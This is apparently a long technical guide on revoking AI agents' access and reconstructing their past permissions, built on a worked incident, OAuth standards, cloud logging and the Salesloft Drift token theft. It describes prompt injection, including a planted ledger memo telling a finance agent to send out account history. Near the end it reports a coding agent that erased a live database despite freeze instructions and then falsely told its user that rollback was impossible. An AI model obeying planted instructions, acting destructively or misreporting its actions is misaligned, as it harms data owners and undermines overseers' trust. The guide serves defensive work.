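The agent's runtime holds an access token, which lets it use the three services, and a refresh token, which it uses to get a new access token every 12 minutes. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) standardised the request that cancels either kind. The program that holds the token sends the request to the issuer, which checks that it gave the token to that program and then invalidates the token.

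Marques can't send this request herself, because the issuer accepts it only from the program that received the token. She could have the runtime send it, but an attacker may control the runtime. The standard allows issuers and data owners to cancel tokens by other means, so the company needs to set up a way for administrators to cancel them at the issuer before an emergency.

Which token she cancels also matters. The standard requires issuers to support cancelling refresh tokens, but only recommends it for access tokens. Cancelling the refresh token should also cancel the access tokens based on the same authorisation, if the issuer supports cancelling access tokens. Cancelling only the access token may leave the refresh token working, and the runtime would then get a new access token at 09:48. The issuer returns the same success code for a token it has cancelled and for one that was never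 valid, so somebody who pastes in a token with a character missing will see a success message while the agent keeps its access.

In the example, the issuer cancels both tokens at 09:41, but the ledger database doesn't check with the issuer before accepting a token. It only verifies the issuer's signature, using a key it already has, and checks the expiry time. Revocation changes neither. The agent's access token dates from 09:36 and lasts 15 minutes. Cancelling the token doesn't stop the runtime that holds it, so the runtime can retry a ledger query at 09:45. The token still passes both checks, and the database returns the rows. The ledger stays accessible until the token expires at 09:51, ten minutes after the cancellation. With a 12-hour token, it would have stayed accessible until 21:36.

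The messaging system instead sends each token it receives to the issuer, which reports whether the token is active. *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (Richer, 2015) describes this method. When the agent tries to post again at 09:41, the issuer reports the token as inactive and the messaging system refuses the request at once. This method adds an extra exchange to every request and depends on the issuer being available.

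To reduce that load, a service may reuse the issuer's responses for a while, but Richer warns that a revoked token can keep working in the meantime. If the document store reuses each response for three minutes and last checked the agent's token at 09:40, it would accept the token until 09:43, even if it had been revoked in between. Richer suggests that highly sensitive systems turn this reuse off.

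A status list is a compromise between checking locally and asking every time. The issuer publishes a list with an entry for each token, and each token contains its position in the list. A service downloads the list now and then and checks tokens against its copy, so a revocation takes effect there after the next download. *Token Status List (TSL)* (Looker, Bastian and Bormann, 2025) specifies the format. It was not yet a finished standard in November 2026, when Looker and colleagues' 2026 draft was in the queue for final editing.

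With shared security signals, the issuer notifies services of changes, so they don't have to query it. *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) defines messages for events including a revoked session, a changed credential and a changed level of risk. A message about a revoked session can include who initiated the revocation, why, and when it happened. The time of the revocation is separate from the time of the message, which comes 168 seconds later in the specification's example. The receiving service still has to match the message to the agent's session and end it. The OpenID Foundation's *CAEP Interoperability Profile* (2026) sets minimum features for products that exchange these messages but doesn't require every product to support every use, so a buyer has to ask which messages a service acts on.

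An organisation can also withdraw access by changing a credential's permissions without changing the credential itself. Temporary AWS credentials last 12 hours by default and 36 hours at most, according to AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials*. They remain valid until they expire, but AWS's *Permissions for temporary security credentials* explains that AWS checks their permissions each time they are used. An administrator can therefore add a rule that refuses all requests made with credentials issued before a chosen time.

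That rule applies to everyone who uses the role, so if the invoice agent shared a role with a payroll agent, both would stop. It doesn't apply to sessions that start after the cut-off, so an agent that can still take on the role will get back in. AWS notes that it also has no effect on requests signed with a user's long-term keys. For the ledger, the equivalent would be to remove the agent's database account's right to read supplier_entries. That would have blocked the read at 09:45, whatever the token's expiry time.

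### Revoking access through a delegation chain

The invoice agent isn't allowed to delegate, which makes Marques's job easier. Suppose it had passed G2 to a sub-agent that reads scanned invoices, and the sub-agent had sent the scans to an outside text-recognition company. Marques would first have to stop the invoice agent from delegating, because otherwise it could start new sub-agents while she was cancelling the old ones. Then she would follow the recorded chain of grants downwards and cancel each grant.

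The OAuth standard's cascading revocation helps only with tokens based on the same authorisation, and the sub-agent may have obtained a separate authorisation. If the outside company issues its own tokens, Marques can only ask it to cancel them and wait for an answer. Surapani and colleagues list revocation across several steps of delegation as an open problem, including how quickly partner organisations learn that earlier claims about an agent no longer hold.

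Cancelling grants downwards may not be enough either. If an attacker has taken over the sub-agent, the invoice agent has already read its output. Surapani and colleagues' threat model includes a sub-agent that gets the agent above it to act outside the task. Marques should suspend the invoice agent too, at least until somebody has checked what the sub-agent sent it.

### Cloudflare's Trust Ratchet

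Marques acted only after the agent had tried to leak something. The Trust Ratchet, a component of Silverlock's Agent Access Model, withdraws access earlier, before the agent receives the data that would make the access dangerous. It is called a ratchet because it can only narrow what a task may do. A policy lists in advance which events trigger it, such as a read of protected data, and which capabilities each event removes for the rest of the task.

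When the agent requests protected data, the runtime fetches the response but withholds it from the model. Every enforcement point then switches to the narrower rules, discards its cached decisions and confirms the change. The runtime cancels work that began under the old rules or lets it finish, and the network controls close open connections or reauthorise them. The model receives the data only after every enforcement point has confirmed the change.

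Silverlock illustrates this with the nightly finance agent, which is allowed to fetch a report from a payment processor, read two ledgers, contact the processor's support desk about certain problems and post a summary to a finance channel. Once the agent has fetched the report, the ratchet removes its access to the processor and the support desk. The agent then reads a ledger memo in which an attacker has planted an instruction to attach the full account history to a support case. It tries, but the runtime refuses because that operation is no longer available. The network controls separately block a direct connection to the same destination.

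For the invoice agent, the trigger could be opening the first file in the invoice folder, since those files contain bank details. The ratchet could then restrict G3 to the fixed form suggested earlier, which has no field for a bank account number. But the ledger database, as set up, couldn't confirm a rule change, so the agent would never receive its first invoice. The company would need a gateway in front of the ledger that could confirm the change on its behalf.

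The ratchet avoids the delays of ordinary revocation because the system can withhold the data until every enforcement point is ready. Marques can't do that because the agent already has the invoices. The ratchet responds only to events listed in the policy. Silverlock adds that the ratchet doesn't prove the remaining outputs safe, and that a broad policy will also block harmless work.

### What the revocation record must contain

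Marques's record of the revocation might look like this, with all times in UTC.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Revocation ID and manifest | REV-0207; INV-RECON-2026-03, version 1 |
| Decided by | Sofia Marques, security officer on duty |
| Reason | Refused message at 09:38 containing a bank account number; possible prompt injection |
| Decided | 2 April 2026, 09:40 |
| Sent | 2 April 2026, 09:41, to the token issuer |
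| Grants and tokens covered | G1, G2 and G3; the refresh token; the access token issued at 09:36 |
| Copies and sub-agents | One copy of the access token in the runtime's debug log; no sub-agents |
| What stayed open | Document store until 09:43; ledger until 09:51; the agent kept the invoices and ledger rows it had already read |

| System | How it learns of a revocation | Refusal confirmed | Access after 09:41 |
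|---|---|---|---|
| Messaging system (G3) | Asks the issuer at each request | 09:41, refused a post | None |
| Document store (G2) | Asks the issuer, reuses answers for three minutes | 09:44, refused a test request | Possible until 09:43; no reads |
| Ledger database (G1) | Doesn't learn of it | 09:52, refused a test request | Possible until 09:51; one read at 09:45 |

The separate times show where the delays arose. Marques took two minutes to decide and a minute to send the instruction, and the ledger then stayed open for ten more minutes. A single revocation time would hide that last delay, which is the longest and the easiest to fix. The company also has to decide which time ends the grants. Here they end when the instruction is sent, so the agent was still allowed to read the ledger at 09:40 but not at 09:45.

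A revocation should count as confirmed only once the system has refused a request, since acknowledging a message doesn't show that the system acted on it. The simplest check is to try the revoked token on each service. Marques didn't test the ledger until 09:52. If she had tested it at 09:42, she would have found it open and had three minutes to get the database account blocked before the agent's read.

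Like any other change to the manifest, the revocation has to be a new entry in its history. Suppose an investigator in November finds two ledger reads in the database log, at 09:15 and 09:45. With both the grant and the revocation on file, the investigator can see that G1 allowed the first read and that the second came four minutes after G1 was withdrawn. If Marques had deleted G1, both reads would look like intrusions. If Marques had overwritten G1's latest end with 09:41, the revocation would look like a planned expiry, and the investigator would have no reason to ask what had gone wrong.

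The services' logs can't replace the missing entry. Richer advises issuers not to tell a service why a token is inactive, because that would disclose too much about the issuer's internal state. The refusal in the messaging system's log could therefore mean that the token had expired, had been revoked or had never existed.

Surapani and colleagues propose four states for an agent's identity (registered, active, suspended and retired) to keep revocation distinct from deletion. Revoking access requires removing the rule from the enforcement point, or the access would continue. The manifest must still record that the rule existed, because the next section's queries about past permissions depend on that record.

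### The theft of Salesloft Drift's tokens

In August 2025, stolen tokens led to a mass revocation that shows how much such a measure can leave unresolved. Drift, made by the sales software company Salesloft, is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites. Many companies had connected it to Salesforce, where they keep customer records, and Drift held the OAuth tokens for those connections. According to Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*, attackers had access to Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June. They then got into Drift's cloud environment and took the tokens. The chat agent's standing access was enough for the attackers, so they didn't have to manipulate it.

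*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the attackers used the tokens from 8 August until at least 18 August to export data from many companies' Salesforce systems. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all the Drift application's active access and refresh tokens.

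The revocation on 20 August came three days too late for Cloudflare. Cloudflare's timeline (2025) shows that the attacker first logged in to the company's Salesforce system on 12 August and studied the data over the next two days. On 17 August, the attacker copied the text of Cloudflare's customer support cases in just over three minutes, then deleted the export job to hide the theft. Cloudflare's team reconstructed what had happened from the remaining logs. Salesforce and Salesloft notified Cloudflare on 23 August, three days after the revocation.

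Salesloft's first notice made the delay worse. The company asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce to invalidate their existing tokens, but didn't mention that the tokens had been stolen (Krebs on Security, 2025). A customer who took this for routine maintenance had no reason to look for missing data. A revocation message needs to include the reason as well as the instruction.

The revocation was also too narrow. Salesloft initially told customers who hadn't connected Drift to Salesforce that the problem didn't affect them. On 28 August, Google's investigation confirmed that the attackers had also taken tokens for Drift Email and had used them on 9 August to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google then revoked those tokens, more than a week after the revocation at Salesforce. Some customers had connected Drift to other services with keys they managed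 themselves. Salesloft couldn't revoke these keys, so each customer had to revoke them at each service.

Cloudflare's customers had sometimes pasted tokens into support cases, and Cloudflare found 104 of its own tokens in the stolen data. It replaced them between 26 and 29 August, at least nine days after the theft, and found no suspicious activity involving them. Responding to a stolen token therefore means both revoking it and searching the data it gave access to for other credentials.

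Reconnecting was also risky. On 20 August, Salesloft asked customers to authorise new connections, which put new tokens into Drift. In its summary of the completed investigation, Salesloft dates the intrusion from 22 March to 5 September, the day it took Drift offline. Salesloft doesn't report any theft of the new tokens, but it would have been safer to confirm that the attackers were out before asking customers to reconnect.

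### Stopping an agent halfway through a change

Cutting off access can also disrupt work. Salesforce also disabled Salesloft's other integrations as a precaution, although the investigation had found no malicious activity in them. Both systems kept running, but updates made in one no longer reached the other. Salesloft's staff had to help customers reconcile their data before they could turn synchronisation back on.

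Revoking access can interrupt a change halfway, as an expiring token can, but the orchestrator gets no warning of a revocation, so it can't hold back the next step. For example, if someone revokes an agent's access after it deletes a firewall's old rules but before it writes the new ones, the firewall is left with no rules.

Lodderstedt and colleagues require programs that use OAuth to cope with the sudden loss of a token at any time. The best preparation for an agent is to avoid any period in which losing access would leave a change half-finished. The firewall agent could write the complete new set of rules first and then switch to it in a single step. Where that isn't possible, the runtime should record each step outside the agent's control, so that somebody else can finish the change or undo it. *Intelligent AI Delegation* recommends stricter controls on actions that nobody can undo, such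 as a financial trade, a deleted database or an email to an outsider. For those, a record of the steps only helps people deal with the consequences.

Whether to let an agent finish its current step depends mainly on why its access is being revoked. If the agent's sponsor has left, letting it finish is usually safer, as long as it starts nothing new. If an attacker may be steering the agent, the officer should stop it immediately and accept the damage from interrupting the step. An organisation can settle this for each grant when it writes the manifest, which is easier than deciding during an incident.

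A person or another agent should carry out the repair as a new task, with only the access the repair requires. Restoring the original agent's access so it can clean up would undo the revocation while the agent is still under suspicion.

An officer who isn't sure an alarm is real can suspend the agent instead of retiring it. Systems should still refuse a suspended agent's requests, but if the alarm proves false, the work can resume within the original time limit. That makes it easier to act on weak evidence. Waiting for better evidence might give an attacker three minutes, which was enough time at Cloudflare.

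Stopping the invoice agent does little damage, because it can't change the ledger. But if it had posted some mismatches before 09:38, people in finance might take them for the complete list. Marques has to post in the channel that the list is unfinished, since the agent no longer can.

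## Reconstructing which permissions were active at a past moment

In November, an auditor reviewing access to supplier data finds that the invoice agent read the ledger at 09:45 on 2 April, and asks whether it had permission. Marques had ended the agent's grants at 09:41, but the ledger database accepted its token until 09:51. She was busy with the incident and didn't enter the revocation in the manifest's history until 10:05. The agent therefore read the ledger after Marques had withdrawn its permission, but the database still allowed the read, and the manifest still showed the grants as active at 10:00.

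### Four questions about one moment

The auditor's question can mean four things, and each needs different evidence.

| Question | Evidence | Answer for 09:45 |
|---|---|---|
| What was authorised? | The manifest, with every version and revocation | Nothing |
| What was usable? | The agent's credentials, and the rules each system enforced | Reading the ledger |
| What was used? | The action logs | One ledger read |
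| What did the organisation believe? | The manifest's history as it stood at the time | That all three grants ran until 11:00 |

The authorised permissions are what the grants in force allowed, and they determine whether the read broke the rules. The usable permissions are what the systems would actually have let the agent do. Anyone estimating how much an attacker could have taken needs the usable permissions, but the log of what the agent read may be enough to decide which suppliers to notify.

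The fourth question matters when the auditor has to judge people's decisions. Suppose a colleague of Brandt's noticed the read at 09:50, looked up the manifest, saw that G1 ran until 11:00 and did nothing. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) treats this as a question of whether the decision was justified by what was known at the time. By that test the colleague acted reasonably, and the fault lies in the 24-minute delay in recording the revocation. "Believed" here means what a person consulting the official record would have found, even though Marques knew the record was wrong.

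A permission can also be authorised but not usable. If the token service had failed just before the 09:12 renewal, the agent would have lost access at 09:15 even though its grants were still in force.

Whether an access was authorised also depends on when the organisation's rules require a check. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes checks at the start of a workflow, at each access and before results are returned to the requester, and calls the choice a governance decision. If the company judged the whole task by the permissions active at 09:00, the 09:45 read would count as authorised. But the company ends grants when somebody sends the revocation, so the auditor has to judge each access by the permissions active at the time of that access.

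### What an action log can establish

Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, lists the conditions for delegated authority to be valid when an agent uses it. The authority must have been granted and not revoked, it must cover the action, and it must be in force at that moment. A bare action log shows that the action happened, when, and whether the system permitted it, but not the state of the authority behind it.

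Janssen has planned an experiment in which expert panels answer such questions from plain logs or from richer records, but has not reported results. Even without the experiment, it is clear that the ledger's log line for 09:45 can't show whether Marques revoked anything on 2 April, because the line would be exactly the same if Marques hadn't.

A log gives partial evidence about usable permissions. The successful read at 09:45 proves that the agent could read the ledger then, and a refusal proves that a system was blocking that particular request. The log gives no evidence about requests the agent never made.

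The opposite mistake is to treat permissions as evidence of actions. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) points out that a configuration can show what an agent could do, but only a record of the run shows what it did.

Better logs make past permissions easier to reconstruct. In Silverlock's model, each entry identifies the task and its template, the person who started it, the scope the agent requested, the policy decision and the version of the Trust Ratchet's state. *CATP* (2026), a design for authorising agents on a local machine, issues a signed receipt for a decision. It copies the receipt's policy reference from the entry written when the system made the decision, rather than recalculating it from the current policy file. This prevents the easy mistake of judging an April request by November's policy. *CATP* also holds back any action whose record the system can't save.

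Even this kind of log would not answer the auditor's question. A perfect receipt for 09:45 would show that the database had correctly applied its rule of accepting any signed, unexpired token. To learn whether that rule still matched the organisation's decision, the auditor needs the history of the decision. *Faramesh* (2026) likewise argues that execution logs are not enough to reconstruct why a system permitted or refused an action.

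### Snapshots, change histories and a grant that lasts 20 minutes

An organisation can preserve past permissions by copying them all at intervals, by recording every change, or by doing both.

Suppose the company copies all permissions every midnight. On 14 April, an engineer testing a report gives the invoice agent access to the payroll table at 14:10 and removes it at 14:30. The copies from before and after that day are identical, so an investigator who compares them will conclude that nothing changed.

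If a grant could start at any time of day with equal likelihood, the chance that a snapshot catches it is

chance = min(1, length of the grant ÷ time between snapshots)

A 20-minute grant has a 1.4% chance of appearing in a daily snapshot and a 33% chance of appearing in an hourly one. Only snapshots taken at least every 20 minutes would be certain to catch it. A two-hour grant has an 8.3% chance of appearing in a daily snapshot. In practice the odds are worse, because people grant most access during working hours and a midnight snapshot would miss nearly all of it.

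A change history has entries for 14:10 and 14:30, so it shows the payroll grant with its exact limits. To find the permissions at a given moment, the investigator starts from an empty set and applies each change in order. A single lost entry can make every later answer wrong. The investigator also has to apply each grant's end time, because a grant that expires at 11:00 often leaves no entry when nobody acts to end it.

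With both kinds of record, the investigator starts from the last snapshot before the moment in question and applies only the changes since then.

| Method | The payroll grant | If the system fails to record one change |
|---|---|---|
| Daily snapshots | Almost always missing | Not applicable, since snapshots don't depend on earlier changes |
| Change history | Both ends on record | Every later answer may be wrong |
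| Snapshots plus changes | Both ends on record | Answers may be wrong until the next snapshot |

The combination also lets the investigator check for missing entries by applying changes up to the next snapshot. If the result doesn't match that snapshot, an entry is missing. A match doesn't prove that every entry is there, because if the system had lost both payroll entries, the replayed permissions would still agree with the midnight copy.

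For short tasks, the orchestrator could save a snapshot of the agent's full permissions when the task starts and after every change, instead of at fixed times. For the invoice task, that means snapshots at 09:00 and 09:41, which would take up very little storage because the task involves only three grants.

### What AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Entra keep

The large cloud platforms keep some of this history themselves, but their defaults differ widely.

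AWS Config, an Amazon service, records how the resources in a customer's account are set up. It can cover users, groups, roles and their policies, and AWS suggests using the history to check whether a user's policies permitted a given action at a past moment. AWS presents the changes to each resource as a timeline, and the recording frequency determines whether the payroll grant appears there. According to AWS's *RecordingMode*, continuous recording captures each change as it happens, while daily recording keeps only the most recent state from the last 24 hours, and only if it differs from the previous record. The agent's permissions are back to what they were by the end of 14 April, so daily recording produces no entry for them.

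AWS keeps Config records for seven years by default, and customers can shorten this to as little as 30 days. CloudTrail, which logs actions in the account, has a free history of the last 90 days. This history covers only management events, such as creating or changing a resource, in the region the customer is viewing. CloudTrail Lake lets customers query their events in SQL, but AWS closed it to new customers from 31 May 2026.

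Google Cloud's *Cloud Asset Inventory documentation* describes a database that holds five weeks of history, including access policies. Administrators can export everything at a chosen time or the changes over a period. One of Google Cloud's example questions is how the policy on a production project has changed in the last 30 days. According to Google Cloud's *Get asset histories*, each result has a start and an end time, which is convenient for checking what applied at a single moment. Administrators can request histories for a project or an organisation, but not for a folder.

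Microsoft keeps Entra's audit and sign-in logs for seven days on the free plan and 30 days on the P1 and P2 plans. Upgrading after an incident doesn't restore expired entries. Microsoft doesn't retain logs of activity through Microsoft Graph, the interface that programs use to reach its services, unless the customer archives them or sends them to an analysis tool. For customers with Purview Audit (Premium), Microsoft keeps Entra audit records for a year by default and up to ten years on request.

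Microsoft Entra also has a backup service, but it runs once a day, so like any daily snapshot it can miss permissions that were granted and removed between backups. Petri's *Microsoft Entra Backup and Recovery Helps Organizations Restore Critical Identity Data* reports that Microsoft raised the retention period from five days to seven when it made the service generally available. A version covering 30 days was in development in September, according to the Microsoft 365 Roadmap (2026). The backups include agent identities, according to *Backup, difference report, and recovery model in Microsoft Entra Backup and Recovery* (2026).

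With default settings, the auditor in November would find little left from 2 April.

| Record | Default retention | Still available in November? |
|---|---|---|
| AWS Config | 7 years | Yes |
| CloudTrail event history | 90 days | No |
| Google Cloud Asset Inventory | 35 days | No |
| Entra audit and sign-in logs | 7 or 30 days | No |
| Entra backups | 7 days | No |
| Purview Audit (Premium) | 1 year | Yes |

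An organisation that wants a longer history has to export the records before they expire. A later section covers how long the law requires it to keep them.

These services also record only what somebody configured in the cloud. They can help establish which permissions were usable, but none of them contains Okafor's purpose, Brandt's approval or the rule that access ends when FIN-3107 closes, so the company has to keep its own history of the manifest.

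### Valid time and recorded time

Marques's revocation took effect at 09:41 but was not recorded until 10:05. A history that stores only one time for each change would lose one of these. If it kept 09:41, nobody could later explain why Brandt's colleague saw an open grant at 09:50. If it kept 10:05, the read at 09:45 would look authorised.

Database researchers distinguish valid time, when a fact held in the world, from recorded time, when the database contained a given version of that fact. Richard Snodgrass and others developed the distinction in work on temporal databases, usually calling recorded time "transaction time". The 2011 edition of the SQL standard added support for both. A database that keeps both is called bitemporal. Several recent designs for agents' memory use the same idea, including *ECHO* (2026), whose lookup takes a pair of times and returns the versions that match both.

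After 10:05, the company's table has these rows for G1. All times are in UTC, on 2 April unless the table gives another date.

| Grant | Valid from | Valid to | Recorded from | Recorded to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | 09:00 | 11:00 | 1 April, 16:45 | 10:05 |
| G1 | 09:00 | 09:41 | 10:05 | (empty) |

The first row is the grant as Brandt approved it. At 10:05 the database closed that row and added the second, without deleting anything. An empty last column means the row is still current, a convention that *A Graph-Native Bitemporal Memory Store for Conversational AI Agents* (2026) also uses.

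This query asks which grants a person looking at 10:00 would have found in force for 09:45:

```sql
SELECT grant_id, valid_to
FROM   grant_history
WHERE  valid_from    <= '2026-04-02 09:45Z'
  AND  valid_to      >  '2026-04-02 09:45Z'
  AND  recorded_from <= '2026-04-02 10:00Z'
  AND (recorded_to   >  '2026-04-02 10:00Z'
       OR recorded_to IS NULL)
```

The query returns G1, G2 and G3, each with an end time of 11:00. If the auditor changes 10:00 to 10:10 in the last three lines, it returns nothing, because by then the record showed that the grants had ended at 09:41. Both answers are correct, and the auditor can get either one in November.

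The condition for empty values (NULL in SQL) is easy to forget, and without it the query skips every current row. A quick test might not reveal the mistake, because the 10:10 query for 09:45 would still correctly return nothing. But the same query for 09:30 would also return nothing, and the auditor would wrongly conclude that the agent had no authority to read the ledger at that time.

The query includes the start of each period and excludes its end. *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents* (2026) defines a grant's validity in the same way, measured by a single authoritative clock. Under this rule, a grant that ends at 09:41:00 does not cover a request made at exactly that time. Without such a rule, two investigators could disagree about whether the request was covered.

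Results showing the database as it stood at a past time should also leave out anything added later. The first row now contains the time 10:05, which was not there at 10:00. *TGMS* (2026), a database design for agents, requires such results to hide values like this.

*TGMS* also separates changes in the world from corrections of mistakes. When Marques ended G1, the world changed. The grant had been in force until then, so the record of that period stands. A correction would be needed if Brandt had approved access only until 10:00 and somebody typed 11:00. The database would then close the wrong version, keep it on file, and add the right one.

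Corrections to permissions, unlike corrections to other data, raise the question of whether the approval or the record determines what was permitted. If engineers set up the systems from the mistyped record, and the agent read the ledger at 10:30, the official record allowed a read that Brandt never approved. The organisation should decide in advance which one counts. It should also not let a correction authorise past actions, or anybody could excuse the 09:45 read by writing on 3 April that G1 had run until noon.

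Recorded time makes that kind of backdating visible, as long as the person making the entry can't set that time. In the graph-native memory store, the caller supplies the valid time and the database assigns the recorded time. This helps only if nobody can alter the entries afterwards, which the next section covers.

### The reconstruction, step by step

The auditor can now work out what the agent's permissions were at 09:45.

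1. Fix the moment and the time zone. The moment is 09:45 UTC on 2 April, which is 10:45 in London. The auditor also has to choose a recorded time, and uses the record as it stands in November for everything except the fourth question.

2. Identify the agent instance. The ledger's log gives an account name and a token identifier. The issuer's log links that token to FIN-3107 and to build 4.2 of the agent, and shows that it dates from 09:36. The account name alone might not be enough, because another task could have been using the same account.

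3. Collect whatever determined the permissions at that moment. This includes version 1 of the manifest, Okafor's own authority, the role of the agent's service, the ledger owner's policy, the token, and the list and versions of the tools. Each must come from a history or a saved copy, since the current settings may have changed since April.

4. Apply expiries and revocations. The latest end was 11:00, and the workflow system hadn't closed FIN-3107, so nothing had expired. Revocation REV-0207 had ended all three grants at 09:41.

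5. Intersect what remains. The auditor combines the grants still in force with the other limits in the same way as for the task's ceiling. No grants were in force, so the result is empty, however much Okafor herself could do. The auditor calculates the usable permissions separately, by asking what each system would have accepted.

6. Compare both results with the action logs. The ledger's log has reads at 09:15 and 09:45. The agent was authorised to make the first and not the second.

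7. State the gaps, including any record that is missing and any conclusion that depends on it.

Step 5 calculates usable permissions from the agent's token, the tools the agent could call and the checks each system made, without using the manifest.

| At 09:45 | Ledger (G1) | Document store (G2) | Messaging system (G3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised | No | No | No |
| Usable | Yes, until 09:51 | No, since 09:43 | No, since 09:41 |
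| Used | One read | No | No |
| Shown in the manifest at the time | Open until 11:00 | Open until 11:00 | Open until 11:00 |
| Evidence for "usable" | The read succeeded | It refused a test at 09:44 | It refused a post at 09:41 |

The auditor also has to establish how much of the ledger the agent could have read. The enforcement point in the runtime applied G1's limits on months and rows. Marques had sent her instruction only to the token issuer, so those limits were still in place at 09:45. But if an attacker controlled the runtime, only the database account's rights, which cover every month, would have limited the reads. The agent could therefore certainly have read the March entries, and possibly those from other months.

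Anybody who found the copy of the token in the debug log could also have used it until 09:51, so the database's entry shows only that somebody with the agent's token read the ledger. The runtime's own log links the read to the agent because it records a matching call to ledger_query at 09:45.

An auditor can conclude that the set of authorised permissions was empty, meaning that no grant covered the read, only if the history is complete. In Zhao's constructed example, an agent emails documents at a firm whose policy requires a person to approve a grant before each external email with an attachment. One email went out after a user clicked a confirmation in the chat window, but the authorisation server's log contains no grant for it. Zhao counts this as a breach because the log is complete for the relevant period. No surviving record contains a grant for a second email either, but the server's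 log for that hour was lost when the firm moved its storage. Zhao considers it undecidable whether this email was a breach, because the lost log may have contained a grant.

Likewise, a second manifest, or a version 2 approved at 09:43, could have authorised the invoice agent's read. The auditor should check that no manifest or version numbers are missing from the sequence, and should report the read as undecidable if any are. *ECHO* treats an empty result as missing evidence, which is a sensible assumption until somebody has shown that the history is complete.

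Identifiers that link records across systems make gaps easier to find. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes that investigators retrieve all of a workflow's decisions by a shared identifier, so that they can use the links between surviving records to tell which ones are missing. For example, if the ledger's log mentioned a token missing from the issuer's log, the auditor would know that the issuer's log was incomplete.

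### Clocks and inherited rights

The 09:45 read comes four minutes after the revocation, but two different clocks produced those times. If the ledger's clock was running five minutes fast, the read really happened at 09:40, while G1 was still in force. The order of two events is certain only when

time between them > largest error of the first clock + largest error of the second

A four-minute gap is enough to establish the order of events if each clock may be off by a minute. It is too short if each may be off by three, because then we can't determine whether the permission was active at the time of the read.

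If nobody compared the clocks at the time, an event that both systems logged can help estimate the difference between them. Marques sent the ledger a test request at 09:52. If her tool logged it at 09:52:10 and the ledger at 09:52:11, the clocks probably differed by about a second, and that difference is unlikely to have changed by minutes since 09:45. An administrator might have reset a clock in between, so that is worth checking.

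Rights that an account inherits from groups are harder to trace. Suppose the agent's database account belongs to a group called finance-readers, and an administrator gives that group access to the payroll table at 09:20. Nothing changes in the manifest or in the account's own settings, but the agent can now read payroll data if no other check stops it. The account's usable rights at a given moment are

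rights of the account = its own rights ∪ the rights of every group it belonged to

with each part taken at that same moment. If groups can contain other groups, the investigator has to follow the whole chain.

Reconstructing permissions granted through groups requires a history of who belonged to each group and what each group could do. A common shortcut is to combine a group's old rights with its current list of members. If somebody removed the agent's account from finance-readers in June, this would hide the access it had in April. Some systems also copy a user's groups into the token when they issue it. In those systems, what a token issued at 09:36 could do at 09:45 would depend on the user's group membership at 09:36.

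Inherited rights can widen only what is usable. The authorised permissions stay within the manifest's grants, and none of those covered payroll.

### Outside services

An organisation can't collect the history of a system that somebody else runs. *Auditable Agents* (2026) notes that when a deployment involves several vendors, each may hold only part of the trace. People also copy agents' output into reports, emails and ticketing systems, which removes the information about how the agent produced it.

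The model is usually an outside service too. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) points out that a provider may silently update or retire a model between an incident and the investigation. By November, the 10 February release may no longer exist. That makes it harder to explain why the agent retried the ledger query, and even the original model might behave differently on a second run. Neither problem affects the reconstruction of permissions, because the checks that allowed or refused each request took place outside the model.

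The auditor needs outside evidence of what each service's access rules were at the time. The safest source is a copy the company made itself. If the invoice agent had used an outside text-recognition service, the company could have saved that account's settings and the service's list of permitted operations when the task began. By November, the supplier may be able to provide only the current settings, in which case the auditor should report the April settings as unknown.

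### Prompts and tool lists that nobody saved

An agent's tools and instructions are often stored in application code or deployment settings, outside the systems that record access. *The AI Governance Gap That Access Control Can't Close*, a personal blog post, gives a plausible example. A release on Tuesday night changes which tools an agent can call, something goes wrong on Wednesday morning, and another release replaces the settings by Thursday. If nobody saved Tuesday's settings, the investigator has to rely on the code's change history, which may not contain them.

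In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) tested how much an investigator can recover from a real agent. They installed OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, on a virtual machine and saved an image of the disk after each action they performed with it. They compared successive images to see which files had changed.

OpenClaw keeps backups of its configuration file, which include permission settings and the time of the last change. Gruber and Hilgert approximate the configuration at a given moment by selecting the most recent version dated before that moment. Comparing successive versions shows what changed.

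The prompt and tools are harder to recover. OpenClaw doesn't permanently store the full text it assembles for the model. It sometimes saves a summary that names the available tools, but the summary leaves out their full descriptions and may disappear or reflect only the latest state. Its logs can partly help, because they list the tools the model could call in each run. The lists don't identify their sessions, so an investigator has to match them to sessions by time.

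When OpenClaw starts, it deletes log files more than 24 hours old. An investigator who restarts the agent two days after an incident to see how it was set up may therefore destroy the best evidence of which tools it had. Copying the disk first avoids this.

Some of the agent's earlier instructions and notes can be recovered from session transcripts. When the agent reads or edits a file, the transcript records the operation and its content, so Gruber and Hilgert could recover older versions of files that later shaped the prompt. The transcript doesn't record edits that a person makes outside the agent. The study covers one version of one product from early 2026, and other agents may store more or less, but it shows that an investigator can't assume an agent has kept its past configuration.

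The company can avoid most of this work by having the orchestrator save a bundle when the task starts and whenever its permissions change. For the invoice agent, the bundle would contain the calculated ceiling, the groups its accounts belonged to and what those groups could do, the token identifiers, the tool definitions, the model release and the prompt as the runtime assembled it.

Saving everything the model reads later in the task would create another confidential store to protect, because by 09:45 that text included suppliers' bank details. Silverlock argues that useful logging doesn't require capturing prompts and responses in full. The runtime could instead record the name and hash of each invoice the agent opened, and leave the invoices in the document store. If the auditor later suspects that an invoice contained a hostile instruction, they can use the hash to check whether the file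 now in the folder is the one the agent read.

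## Protecting the records and testing the controls

The auditor's finding about the 09:45 read depends on records that people inside the company could have changed between April and November. The manifest database's administrator could change the recorded revocation time from 09:41 to 09:50, and the read would then look authorised. The records are good evidence only if someone who doesn't trust the administrator can check that they haven't been altered.

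### Who writes the record

An agent's own account is the weakest evidence of what it did. The UT Austin lecture *Authorization you build* describes how a coding agent on the Replit platform erased a live database in July 2025, despite repeated instructions to freeze the code. The agent then told its user that a rollback was impossible, but the rollback worked.

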